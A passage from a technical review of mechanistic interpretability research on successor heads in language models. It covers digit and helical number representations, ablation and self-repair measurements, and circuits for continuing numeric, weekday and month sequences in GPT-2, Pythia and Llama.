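"Eighth" did get the highest logit. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. It has to be large enough to change the token's place but small enough to leave its sequence unchanged. The tests covered values up to 3, and the final setting was 1 for every sequence except months, which needed 2.

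When the new digit was larger than the old one, the edit worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numerals 20 to 29 and in 53 per cent for months. Months have an extra difficulty because there are twelve of them and only ten digits. The month numbers of "January" (1) and "November" (11) both end in 1, and $f_1$ pushes the head towards "November", which fits with the probe's failure on "January".

The edit mostly failed when the new digit was smaller than the old one. Replacing the 5 in "35" with a 3 produced high logits for numbers in the forties instead of the thirties. Among the numerals 20 to 29, two thirds of the edits to a smaller digit gave a result ten too high.

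When the researchers passed the ten features through the head, the logits for days and letters showed no clear pattern. Yet the head does increment both, so it must get their positions from some other part of the vector. The probe classified four days correctly, which suggests that the last-digit code is weakly present for days, but the head doesn't appear to depend on it.

### The bias towards larger values

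The edits to smaller digits fail because the head favours large values over small ones. When it attends to "fifth", it gives higher logits to the ordinals after "sixth" than to those before it. Swapping two features changes the logits, but not enough to overcome the low starting logit of a smaller value. With numerals, the head can instead promote the next larger number that ends in the new digit, which is why the edited "35" led to the forties.

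The mod-10 features do not have this bias. When passed through the head on their own, they raise the scores of tokens with the correct last digit, with no strong preference for larger or smaller numbers. This is expected for numerals, because the feature $f_5$ is the same in 5, 35 and 95 and so can't determine whether 43 is larger or smaller than the input. For the ordinals from "first" to "ninth", the last digit does determine the order, so the features could have carried the bias, but they do not. Gould and colleagues conclude that the head must use other numerical information, which they did not identify.

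### Numbers as helices

In a later study of how models add, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a candidate for the missing information. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, looking first at the residual stream after layer 0, close to where the mod-10 features appear. There the vector for a number $a$ roughly follows the formula

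$$x_a = C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

with one cosine and one sine for each of the four periods $T$, and with $C$ a matrix fitted to the data. Each pair gives a position on a circle. For $T = 10$, the circle works like a clock face with ten hours, where 3, 13 and 23 all fall on the same spot. The first term grows steadily with $a$. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, and they use this name for the whole structure.

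Ten features for ten digits may look like a rival account, but the two are closely related. Any ten vectors $f_0, \dots, f_9$ can be written exactly as

$$f_n = c + \sum_{m=1}^{5}\left(u_m \cos\frac{2\pi m n}{10} + v_m \sin\frac{2\pi m n}{10}\right)$$

for some fixed vectors $c$, $u_m$ and $v_m$. The terms have periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. A code for the last digit is therefore always a combination of waves with these periods, and the helix includes three of them.

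Whether researchers find ten separate features or a few circles may depend partly on the tool they use. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for every direction it activates, so it tends to represent a circle with many separate directions, each covering a small part. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* and describe the mod-10 features as a hint of circular representations.

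The helix adds the steady rise and the period of 100, which both carry information about a number's size. A successor head that read either one could favour larger values, which would complete the mod-10 account. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition and did not check what successor heads read.

They did test whether models use the helix to add. They gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix formula for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. It rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real vector. The circles without the rising term gave 6.83, so addition relies mostly on the periodic part. Replacing the vector with its nine strongest principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, gave 6.13. These components did better than the helix on integer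 division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so numbers must have some structure that the helix leaves out.

*Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that store a three-digit number as one token. If successor heads read a similar code, that could explain why changing the units digit of "35" does not determine which ten the head outputs.

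### Which models have a usable digit code

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that number embeddings are very similar across language models and that the wave-like pattern persists through their layers. But Fu, Zhou and colleagues showed in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) that a model can't necessarily read a number's last digit from such a pattern.

Researchers found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every trained model they examined, including older word embeddings that do not come from modern language models. The periods appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The researchers then trained several networks on the same text and used linear probes to try to read the remainders. The probe for the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10, scored 85 on a transformer, on a scale where 0 is guessing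 and 100 is perfect. It scored about 0 on an LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, even though the LSTM had the stronger period-10 signal.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network stores a two-digit number as

$$e = A \cdot (\text{last digit}) + B \cdot (\text{tens digit}).$$

The term with $A$ creates a wave with period 10, whatever the value of $B$. If $B$ is small, numbers with the same last digit lie close together, so a linear probe can tell the digits apart. If $B$ is large, the tens digit scatters these numbers among numbers with other last digits, and the probe fails even though the wave is just as strong.

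By this standard, the periodic neurons that Gould and colleagues found would be weak evidence on their own, but their linear probe passes the stricter test. Fu and colleagues also report near-perfect probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 in language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. So the mod-10 code appears to extend well beyond the three models in which Gould and colleagues looked for it with autoencoders.

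### Days and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues found a different kind of circle for days and months. They grouped similar autoencoder directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and looked at the planes these groups span. In one plane, the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order, and in another the twelve months do. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle of months to word statistics. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, and the researchers prove that this regularity produces a circle in word embeddings.

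Models can use circular representations of the days of the week to calculate with them. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They then changed the model's internal vector for the day in the prompt, moving it to another day's point on the circle and replacing the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with the other day's. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, barely better than the 7 expected from guessing.

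Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B finds the answer by adding numbers rather than by turning the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It computes the sum at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18, with features that have periods of 2, 5 and 10. The circle for the answer appears at that token only in layers 22 to 25.

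They showed this by copying part of the residual stream between prompts. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied it from a question about months into an addition problem, the model gave the predicted number in over 60 per cent of cases and never gave a month. (This count includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. Like the edits to "35", these have the right lower digits and the wrong higher one.)

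The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP in that layer. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Probes trained only on ordinary sums could also steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, though the researchers had to scale the features to ten times their usual size.

This strongly supports the idea behind the mod-10 features, that a model can use one decimal code for the places of both numbers and months. It also fits the circles Engels and colleagues found, if the model reads the starting month from its circle and then converts it to a number. But addition in a late MLP is a different operation from succession in an attention head, and Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not extend beyond Llama-3.1-8B.

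It is less clear which features successor heads use to increment days. Feucht and colleagues could steer weekday answers with decimal features, but Gould and colleagues could not steer days in Pythia-1.4B. The experiments used different models, layers and tasks, any of which may explain the difference. For "Friday", the successor head takes its input from the position of that word, where Feucht and colleagues found the seven-day circle at every layer they checked in Llama. A matrix can rotate a circle by one seventh of a turn, which would map each day to the next, including Sunday to Monday. A successor head could therefore increment days correctly without using their last digit.

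Such a head would not need the points between the days to mean anything. Engels and colleagues suggested that these points might have meaning, because "very early on Monday" moves the vector slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle behaves like seven separate states, but they studied only days, which are already discrete.

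A successor head only has to map each day to the next, so seven separate states are enough. To test whether the head uses the circle, one could move "Friday" to the circle's point for "Tuesday" in Pythia-1.4B and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If the head does use the circle, its highest logit among the days should change from "Saturday" to "Wednesday".

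## Measuring what a successor head contributes to predictions

An edit like that would show which features L12H0 reads when it increments a day, but not how often the model depends on the head to increment anything. Most text contains few days, months or numbered items, and the head may write something different when it attends to other words. So Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on ordinary text and measured how much worse its predictions became without L12H0's contribution.

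### The experiment on the Pile

They took 128 passages of 512 tokens each from the Pile, which gives about 65,000 next-token predictions. For each prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. They then replaced the head's output with its average on the direct route to the logits, so later layers still received the original output. If $L_i$ is the normal loss on prediction $i$ and $L_i^{-h}$ is the loss after this change to head $h$, the head's contribution is

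$$\Delta_i^h = L_i^{-h} - L_i .$$

A positive value means that the head improved the prediction. A prediction is a loss-reducing case if $\Delta_i^h$ is positive for L12H0. It is a winning case if ablating L12H0 raises the loss more than ablating any other head in the model.

To classify the head's behaviour, Gould and colleagues compared the correct next token with the tokens the head attended to most. They counted a case as succession if one of the five most attended tokens belonged to a known sequence and the correct token came next in that sequence. If the correct token came later in the sequence but not next, they counted the case as "greater-than" behaviour. Copying required the correct token itself to be among the five. For the acronym rule, they used only the most attended token, whose first letter had to match the last letter of the correct token. For example, "MT" after "Microsoft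 Test Manager (" fits this rule if the head attends most to "Test".

The table gives the results. The examples for acronyms and larger values come from the paper, and the other two are invented.

| Behaviour | Head attends to | Correct next token | Winning cases (%) | Reduced loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | "Monday" | "Tuesday" | 43.4 | 38.2 |
| Acronyms | "Defense" | "OSD" | 23.8 | 10.8 |
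| Larger values | "first" | "third" | 18.9 | 10.5 |
| Copying | "Paris" | "Paris" | no separate figure | 11.7 |
| Other | – | – | 14.0 | 28.7 |

Each percentage in the last column is the sum of $\Delta_i$ over the loss-reducing cases of one kind, divided by the sum over all loss-reducing cases. One prediction on which the head lowers the loss by 2 therefore counts as much as 200 predictions on which it lowers the loss by 0.01. The percentages show how the total reduction is split among the kinds of case but not how large it is, so a head that barely affected the model could have the same percentages.

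Succession is the largest identified behavior in both columns, but it accounts for less than half of each. The unexplained share is twice as large for reduced loss as for winning cases. Winning cases are those where L12H0 matters more than any other head, so perhaps its clearest behaviors are concentrated there, while the rest of the reduced loss includes many small effects with no obvious pattern.

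### Why the head counts as polysemantic

Some of these behaviours could come from a single mechanism. A head with L12H0's bias towards larger values will sometimes help to predict "third" after attending to "first", even without a separate mechanism for doing so. If succession and greater-than were the head's only behaviours, "successor head" would still be a fair description.

Acronyms are harder to explain this way, because "Defense" belongs to no ordered list in which "OSD" comes next. Copying an ordinary word doesn't involve an order either. Gould and colleagues therefore call the head polysemantic. One OV matrix can perform all these tasks because it responds differently to different parts of the input vector. It can map information about a token's place in an order to the next place, and information about a word's first letter to an acronym.

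If removing L12H0 makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, the increase in loss comes from worse predictions of acronyms and copied tokens as well as successors, so it can't be used as a measure of succession.

### Numbered lists

A better test of succession uses text in which the next token has to be a successor. Gould and colleagues gave the model 64 prompts containing numbered lists, and L12H0 was the winning head in all 64. Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The result also shows that the head attends to the right item when the prediction depends on it, which the successor score does not measure.

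This measure only compares heads with each other. Even if L12H0 had the largest effect of any head on every list, the model might still continue most of the lists correctly without it, using MLPs or several weaker heads.

An earlier component might also have computed the successor before L12H0 wrote it. Gould and colleagues looked for the successor in the first MLP's output using the Tuned Lens, which trains a small translation for each layer so that its vectors can be read as next-token predictions. They rarely found it, but this check doesn't cover the layers between that MLP and L12H0.

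### How the result depends on the kind of ablation

Gould and colleagues repeated the Pile analysis with other ablations. Succession's share of the reduced loss was 38.2 per cent for direct-effect mean ablation, 33 per cent for direct-effect resampling ablation, 27 per cent for total-effect mean ablation and 6.5 per cent for indirect-effect mean ablation. (The last figure also helps to settle the confusion over names mentioned earlier: if the main experiment had used the indirect procedure, succession's share should have been close to 6.5 per cent.)

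The two direct figures concern what the head itself adds to the logits. They are close, so the importance of succession depends little on whether the experimenter replaces the head's output with an average or with its output on another text. The total figure concerns what the model loses when every later layer also runs without the head's normal output. Succession is still a substantial part of that loss.

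The indirect figure reflects how later layers use the head's output. Succession is a small part of this, so these layers seem to use L12H0 mainly for something else. Some of the effect may also be general disruption, because the later layers receive an input they would not normally see. The direct figures support the claim that L12H0 writes successors into the logits, but the evidence that later components depend on it for succession is weak.

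The four percentages can't be added or subtracted, because each is a share of a different total. The drop from 38.2 to 27 per cent therefore does not mean that later layers replace some of the missing successors. Testing that would require measuring the size of the effects on the same predictions.

### Ablation in Anthropic's model

Ameisen and Batson instead gave their 18-layer model whole sequences, such as "1 2 3 4 5", and replaced each head's output with its mean. They measured the change in the correct successor's logit, averaged over all sequences and tokens. The three heads with the highest weight scores ranked first, third and fifth on this measure. So in this model too, heads chosen only from their weights mattered when the model continued a sequence.

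The heads ranked second and fourth had low succession scores and were in layers 3 and 5, while the three successor heads were in layers 10, 11 and 13. Ameisen and Batson suggest that the early heads may affect the queries or keys of the successor heads, or change what later MLPs do. For example, an early head might help a successor head attend to the latest number. Removing the early head would then lower the logit of the next number, even though the early head doesn't increment anything itself.

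Ranking heads by ablation does not, in general, identify what each head does. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated every head in GPT-2 Small on a task that required completing a repeated list of four words. Four of the five heads with the largest effects were in the first two layers. Huang did not claim that these heads perform induction, because the effects show only that the task suffers without them. In Ameisen and Batson's model, the weight scores separately show which heads write successors.

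They also tried a faster method, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an ablation from the model's gradients. If $h$ is a head's output, $\bar h$ its replacement and $\ell$ the logit of the correct token, the estimate is

$$\ell(\bar h) - \ell(h) \approx (\bar h - h)\cdot \nabla_h \ell .$$

Attribution approximates the logit's change between the two outputs as linear, so the experimenter can estimate the effects of all heads together instead of running the model again for each one. The same head ranked first by every method, including attribution, but otherwise the attribution scores agreed poorly with the ablations, the weight scores and the component analysis. This disagreement surprised Ameisen and Batson, who did not give a cause.

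Known weaknesses in attribution patching might contribute to its disagreements with ablation. *AtP* (2024) identifies two ways it can miss an important component. If attention is already almost entirely on one token, a small change in a query or key barely moves it, so the gradient is close to zero even when a large change would matter. Positive and negative effects can also nearly cancel, in which case a small error in the estimate can hide the effect that remains. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) notes that there is still no general account of when the approximation can be trusted. Where the methods disagree about the effect of removing a head, the ablation result should count for more, since it measures the effect that attribution patching only estimates.

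### When later layers compensate

Even an exact ablation can give too low an estimate of what a head does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer would compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

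$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up 0.3.

In a test on a million tokens of the Pile, Pythia-1B compensated for the removal of many of its heads, an effect called self-repair. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Informal observations suggest that previous-token and induction heads aren't repaired, so compensation may differ between head types.

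Removing a head can understate its contribution because other heads can compensate. GPT-2 Small uses three heads called name movers to predict "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up most of the difference. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

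Ranking heads by ablation in the intact model can miss such backups, because removing one of them changes little while the name movers are still working. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each candidate both in the intact model and after removing the name movers, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, instead of the name movers, the ranking was no better than chance. The same procedure would work for succession, by removing L12H0 and then looking for heads whose ablation does more harm to numbered lists than it did before.

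Some of the compensation comes from the final normalization step rather than from other heads or MLPs. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the logits. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on every such token under zero ablation and on about 91 per cent of them under resampling. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

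#### Backups or released opposition

Researchers disagree about what the other components are doing. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components were already counteracting the removed signal, and that ablation only stops them from doing so. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example in which one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response. If the first is removed, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

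To distinguish the two accounts, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention. They gave four models true and false statements and gradually moved the activity of one or two important neurons from its value on one statement towards its value on the opposite one. If a component switched on only after enough damage, its response should show a bend. Of the 81 downstream components they tested, 68 instead responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the original signal.

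These results make a sudden switch less likely for the components tested, but they do not rule out backups elsewhere. If later components normally subtract part of what L12H0 writes, its direct effect overstates its net contribution to the prediction. Its total effect understates what it does in the intact model if a dormant head can take over from it.

Measuring the direct effect avoids compensation by later heads and MLPs, since they continue to receive the original output. Self-repair is therefore less likely to distort the 38.2 per cent figure than the 27 per cent figure. But only the total effect includes what the model can do without the head, so a study of a head's importance needs both. Rushing and Nanda add that self-repair is less of a problem for researchers looking for the main parts of a circuit, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and partial repair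 doesn't hide them. Self-repair could still change the order of heads with similar effects, such as those in the middle of Ameisen and Batson's ranking.

Comparing ablation results between models needs more care. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied name-retrieval heads in six Pythia models and compared ablations that removed the same direct contribution of 0.5 logits. In the 410M model, the rest of the network made up about 0.55 logits, slightly more than was removed. In the 12B model, it made up only about 0.12, leaving a loss of about 0.38. If successor heads follow the same pattern, a successor head in a large model could look more important than one in a small model simply because the rest of the network makes up less of the loss.

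### Averages that hide rare use

Most tokens in ordinary text are not successors, so an average over all tokens can hide a head's large effect on a few of them. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 1 on 50 tokens and raises it by 0.01 on 5,000 others. Its average effect is zero, but it makes the correct token almost three times as likely in those 50 cases.

Rushing and Nanda deal with this by looking at the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head has the largest direct effect. Gould and colleagues use winning and loss-reducing cases, which also reveal rare uses. Both choices leave out predictions that the head made worse. Judging whether a head is useful overall requires its average effect on all tokens as well as its effect on the tokens where it helps most.

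Averaging over sequences can also hide a head's contribution. Ameisen and Batson's ranking combines numbers, letters, days and months, so a head that mattered only for days could rank low. Separate results for each sequence would reveal such a head.

The choice of measure can also hide an effect. On Huang's word-copying task, GPT-2 Small was right 99.5 per cent of the time, so a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. On simple addition the model was never right, so its accuracy could not fall. Huang recommends measuring the probability of the correct answer, which can change in both situations. The two successor-head studies use loss and logits, which have the same advantage.

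### Categories chosen after seeing the cases

The four behaviours describe what Gould and colleagues saw the head do on the Pile. Rules written to fit observed cases may fit those cases better than new ones. Loose rules can also match by accident. Common words recur throughout a passage, so a head may attend to an earlier "the" just before the next "the" without helping the model copy it. Some cases fit two descriptions. For example, if "3" has already appeared and the head attends to both "2" and "3", a correct "3" could be a successor or a copy.

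One remedy is to split the examples, as Huang did when choosing the five most important heads on one half and testing them on the other. On the second half, those heads had an average effect of 0.41 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. For L12H0, researchers could write the rules using 64 of the Pile passages, then count the cases in the other 64 without changing the rules. Applying the same rules to other heads in layer 12, as a matched control, would show how often the rules fit by chance.

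Researchers can also check whether a head matters more for the task it is named after than for an unrelated one. Huang compared copying with addition and first found weak evidence that the five heads mattered more for copying ($p = 0.078$). The evidence was weaker in a larger run planned in advance ($p = 0.274$). The heads clearly affected copying, but Huang could not conclude that they were specific to it.

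Huang also found an error in existing ablation code. The code zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all its heads together, so it didn't remove any single head. None of the five heads that seemed most important under this method were among the top five under the correct one. Researchers should therefore confirm that their code changes only the head they intend to remove before they rely on an ablation.

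The numbered-list test partly answers the objection about categories, because the weight score had already defined succession and a list has a correct next number regardless of how anyone sorts the cases. Ameisen and Batson suggest extending such tests to years and to natural prose, such as "The next day, Tuesday". Pairing each phrase with one of similar length that needs no successor would show whether the head matters specifically for incrementing.

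## The circuit that continues a sequence

In a bare list such as "Monday Tuesday", the current token is also the latest member of the sequence, so a successor head can attend to its own position. Xu saw this pattern in the leading candidate heads of OLMo and OLMoE, but not in Pythia 1B. Continuing a sequence in prose is harder because the current token may not belong to the sequence. In the prompt "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March. Grant was born in", the model predicts the next word at the last "in". A successor head at that position makes "April" more likely only if it attends to "March", so other components have to pick out the months from the surrounding words and find the latest one.

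Lan and colleagues looked for those components in GPT-2 Small. In the circuit they propose, heads 1.5 and 4.4 detect the members of the sequence, head 7.11 carries this information to the last position, and head 9.1 attends to the latest member and promotes its successor. Lan and colleagues think MLP 9, which follows head 9.1 in the same layer, does most of the incrementing, whereas Gould and colleagues attribute this to the successor head.

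### Pruning GPT-2 Small

The prompts followed three patterns ("born in", "lost in" and "done in") and contained numerals, number words or months, with 1,536 prompts of each kind. The sequences ran from 1 to 12, so that numbers and months covered the same range. Lan and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model gave the correct answer at least twice the probability of the incorrect one. They measured performance by the logit difference,

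$$\Delta = \ell(\text{successor}) - \ell(\text{last member}),$$

which for the prompt about Grant is the logit of "April" minus the logit of "March". A component can therefore help either by raising the successor or by lowering the last member.

To remove a component, they replaced its output with its mean over corrupted prompts. These keep the other words but swap the sequence for random members of the same kind, so that "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4". The replacement still carries the information that the prompt contains numbers, but not that they count upwards. The search for the circuit, called iterative pruning, then ran as follows:

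1. Start with every head and every MLP.
2. Go from the last layer to the first, replacing one component at a time. If the logit difference stays above 80 per cent of its original value, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise restore the component.
3. Do the same from the first layer to the last, and keep alternating until a sweep removes nothing.
4. Test each connection between the remaining components in a similar way, by replacing only what one component passes to another (path patching).

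The threshold applies to all the replacements together, so the finished circuit can leave out components that jointly account for a fifth of the logit difference. The order of removal also matters, because if two heads can stand in for each other, the search may discard whichever it tests first and keep the other. Lan and colleagues found several slightly different circuits that performed about equally well, but the most important heads appeared in most of them.

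The circuits for the three kinds of sequence overlap but are not identical. All but one of the heads in the numerals circuit also belong to the number-word circuit. Run on its own, the numerals circuit keeps only 48 per cent of the full model's logit difference on number words, but 114 per cent on months. A circuit can exceed 100 per cent because pruning also removes components that lower the logit difference.

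### What each head does

Lan and colleagues inferred what the heads do mainly from their attention patterns. To tell heads 1.5 and 4.4 apart, they used prompts with the months in order and the numerals out of order. In head 1.5, months attended to earlier months and numerals to earlier numerals, while in head 4.4 only the months attended to earlier tokens of their kind. Head 1.5 seems to detect tokens of a similar kind, while head 4.4 responds only when those tokens are in order. Neither head detects every kind of similar token, since names did not attend to other names.

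Head 7.11 receives the output of both detectors. At the last position, it attends to the members of the sequence, more to recent ones than to early ones. Head 9.1 receives the output of heads 4.4 and 7.11 and attends strongly only to the latest member.

The table shows the percentage of the logit difference lost when each component is removed. The "circuit" columns give the loss when the component is removed from the pruned circuit, and the "full" columns when it is removed from the full model.

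| Component | Numerals, circuit | Numerals, full | Number words, circuit | Number words, full | Months, circuit | Months, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.1 | 44.3 | 4.6 | 78.7 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 29.9 |
| Head 1.5 | 27.8 | 14.3 | 18.7 | 38.0 | not in circuit | 13.2 |
| Head 4.4 | 33.2 | 13.1 | 34.1 | 52.1 | 73.2 | 54.4 |
| Head 7.11 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 44.8 | 61.5 | 45.4 | 46.6 |
| Head 9.1 | 34.9 | 8.8 | 27.7 | 29.9 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
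| MLP 9 | – | 71.3 | – | 84.1 | – | 84.0 |

Removing head 0.1 causes some of the largest losses in performance, but the head probably has little to do with sequences. Earlier work found that it detects repeated tokens, and these prompts repeat phrases such as "born in". Testing prompts with more varied wording would show whether the head still matters.

For numerals, removing head 9.1 causes a loss of 34.9 per cent in the circuit but only 8.8 per cent in the full model. Lan and colleagues suggest that the full model has backup routes for numerals, which pruning removes. For number words, removing any head in the table causes a larger loss in the full model than in the circuit. Backup routes can't explain this, but the heads may also feed components that pruning had replaced.

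Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, repeated the work on numerals and compared GPT-2 Small with DistilGPT2, a six-layer model trained to reproduce GPT-2's outputs. The losses they report for heads 1.5, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 match those of Lan and colleagues to within 0.01 percentage points. Because the two studies used the same data and similar methods, the match confirms the calculation but adds little independent evidence. Their probes changed the description of head 1.5, which seems mainly to encode the previous numeral and only secondarily to detect similar members.

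DistilGPT2 has counterparts of heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 but not of 1.5. Removing one of these counterparts reduces its logit difference by 73 to 88 per cent, compared with 33 to 42 per cent in GPT-2 Small. DistilGPT2, which is the smaller model, seems to have fewer alternatives when a head is missing. Since it learned from GPT-2's outputs, the resemblance doesn't show that a model trained separately would develop the same circuit.

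### Counterparts in Llama-2-7B

Llama-2-7B, which Meta trained separately, is a better test of that. Lan and colleagues pruned its 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs in a single backward sweep, using sequences with no other words. They limited the numerals to 1 through 9 because the model splits "10" into two tokens. Three heads mattered for every kind of sequence. The table gives the percentage loss from removing each one from the pruned circuit.

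| Head | Apparent job | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | Detects members in order | 29.2 | 21.3 | 12.9 |
| 16.0 | Unclear | 27.0 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| 20.17 | Promotes the successor | 56.8 | 40.0 | 27.3 |

Head 5.25 resembles head 4.4 in GPT-2 Small, because it detects numbers or months only when they are in order. Head 20.17 attends to the latest member, as head 9.1 does. Its successor score is 33.3 per cent, against an average of 0.46 per cent for all heads. This is well below the 87.4 per cent of head 9.1 on numerals, even though Lan and colleagues use a lenient score that counts a token as passed if its successor is among the five highest logits. (The same rule explains how head 9.1 can also have a copy score of 59 per cent.)

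The two models therefore share an early head that detects ordered members and a later head that promotes the successor. The other components match less closely. Llama's head 16.0 looks slightly like head 7.11, but its role is unclear from its attention pattern. Most of Llama's MLPs were necessary, so none stands out as MLP 9 does. The full circuits have between 80 and 100 components.

#### Removing whole sets of heads

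Lan and colleagues next tested whether Llama-2-7B needs these circuits for other tasks. For each kind of sequence, they set the outputs of all the attention heads in its circuit (about 80 to 90) to zero and gave the model 50 prompts of each type. For comparison, they removed 50 random sets of 100 heads. The table shows the percentage of prompts the model then got wrong. The middle column gives the range across the three circuits.

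| Prompt | Heads from a sequence circuit removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting in ones | 96–100 | 3 |
| Counting in twos | 96–100 | 7.7 |
| Counting in threes | 100 | 28 |
| Counting in tens | 96–100 | 4 |
| Counting in hundreds | 100 | 8.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 98–100 | 32.8 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 92–96 | 20 |
| One-digit addition | 46–92 | 15.6 |
| One-digit subtraction | 46–74 | 12.4 |

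Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that sequence continuation and arithmetic share circuits. The results show that each set contains heads the model needs for both, but not which heads these are or what they do. Pruning would keep a head that helps the model read any short string of numbers, and removing that head would damage sums too, even if it had no part in incrementing. The random sets are also a weak baseline, because they exclude the 16 heads that all three circuits share and Lan and colleagues did not match them to the same layers. A set of similar size, pruned in the same way for an unrelated task, would be a better control.

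Removing only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 gives more specific but weaker evidence. Lan and colleagues tested this on questions that the intact model answered correctly, such as "If this month is August, and 9 months pass, what month is it?" The model got 37.2 per cent of these wrong without the three heads, and 12.6 per cent wrong without three random heads. On questions about dates, it got 24.4 per cent wrong without the three heads and 9.2 per cent wrong without three random ones. For example, when asked for the date 26 days after August 19th, the model answered September 12th instead of September 14th. But for most prompts as simple as "1 2 3", around 40 to 80 heads had to be removed before the model failed. The three heads contribute to counting, but the model can often count without them.

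#### Sequences with other steps

A head that turns 6 into 7 gives the wrong answer after "2 4 6". But when Lan and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B on sequences with larger steps, they again found heads 16.0 and 20.17, along with a new head, 6.11, that was especially important. Either head 20.17 does more than add one, or the model uses it in these sequences for something other than finding the next number up.

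*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1–8B* (2026) describes a mechanism that could handle such sequences. The study concludes from probes and patching experiments that the model represents the differences between neighbouring numbers, finds an earlier occurrence of the latest difference, retrieves the difference that followed it, and adds that to the last number. In "1 3 4 6 7", the differences are 2, 1, 2 and 1. The earlier 1 was followed by a 2, so the next number is 9. Counting in ones is the special case in which every difference is 1, so a model with this mechanism could count without a successor head. Other circuits for ordered quantities may also serve several tasks. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), for example, reports heads that track how much of a sentence of a given length is left.

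### Does the head or the MLP add one?

Gould and colleagues credit the successor head with continuing the sequence because its OV matrix maps one member to the next without relying on later layers. Their weight table and direct-effect measurements both support this.

Lan and colleagues base their case for MLP 9 partly on the logit lens, a method that applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model to see which token scores highest. The top token was usually the last member of the sequence after MLP 8 and the next member after MLP 9. They saw this change in 1,531 of the 1,536 prompts with numerals, 1,396 of those with number words and 1,495 of those with months. Removing MLP 9 also hurts performance far more than removing head 9.1. They suggest that the head may only boost the answer or act as a backup.

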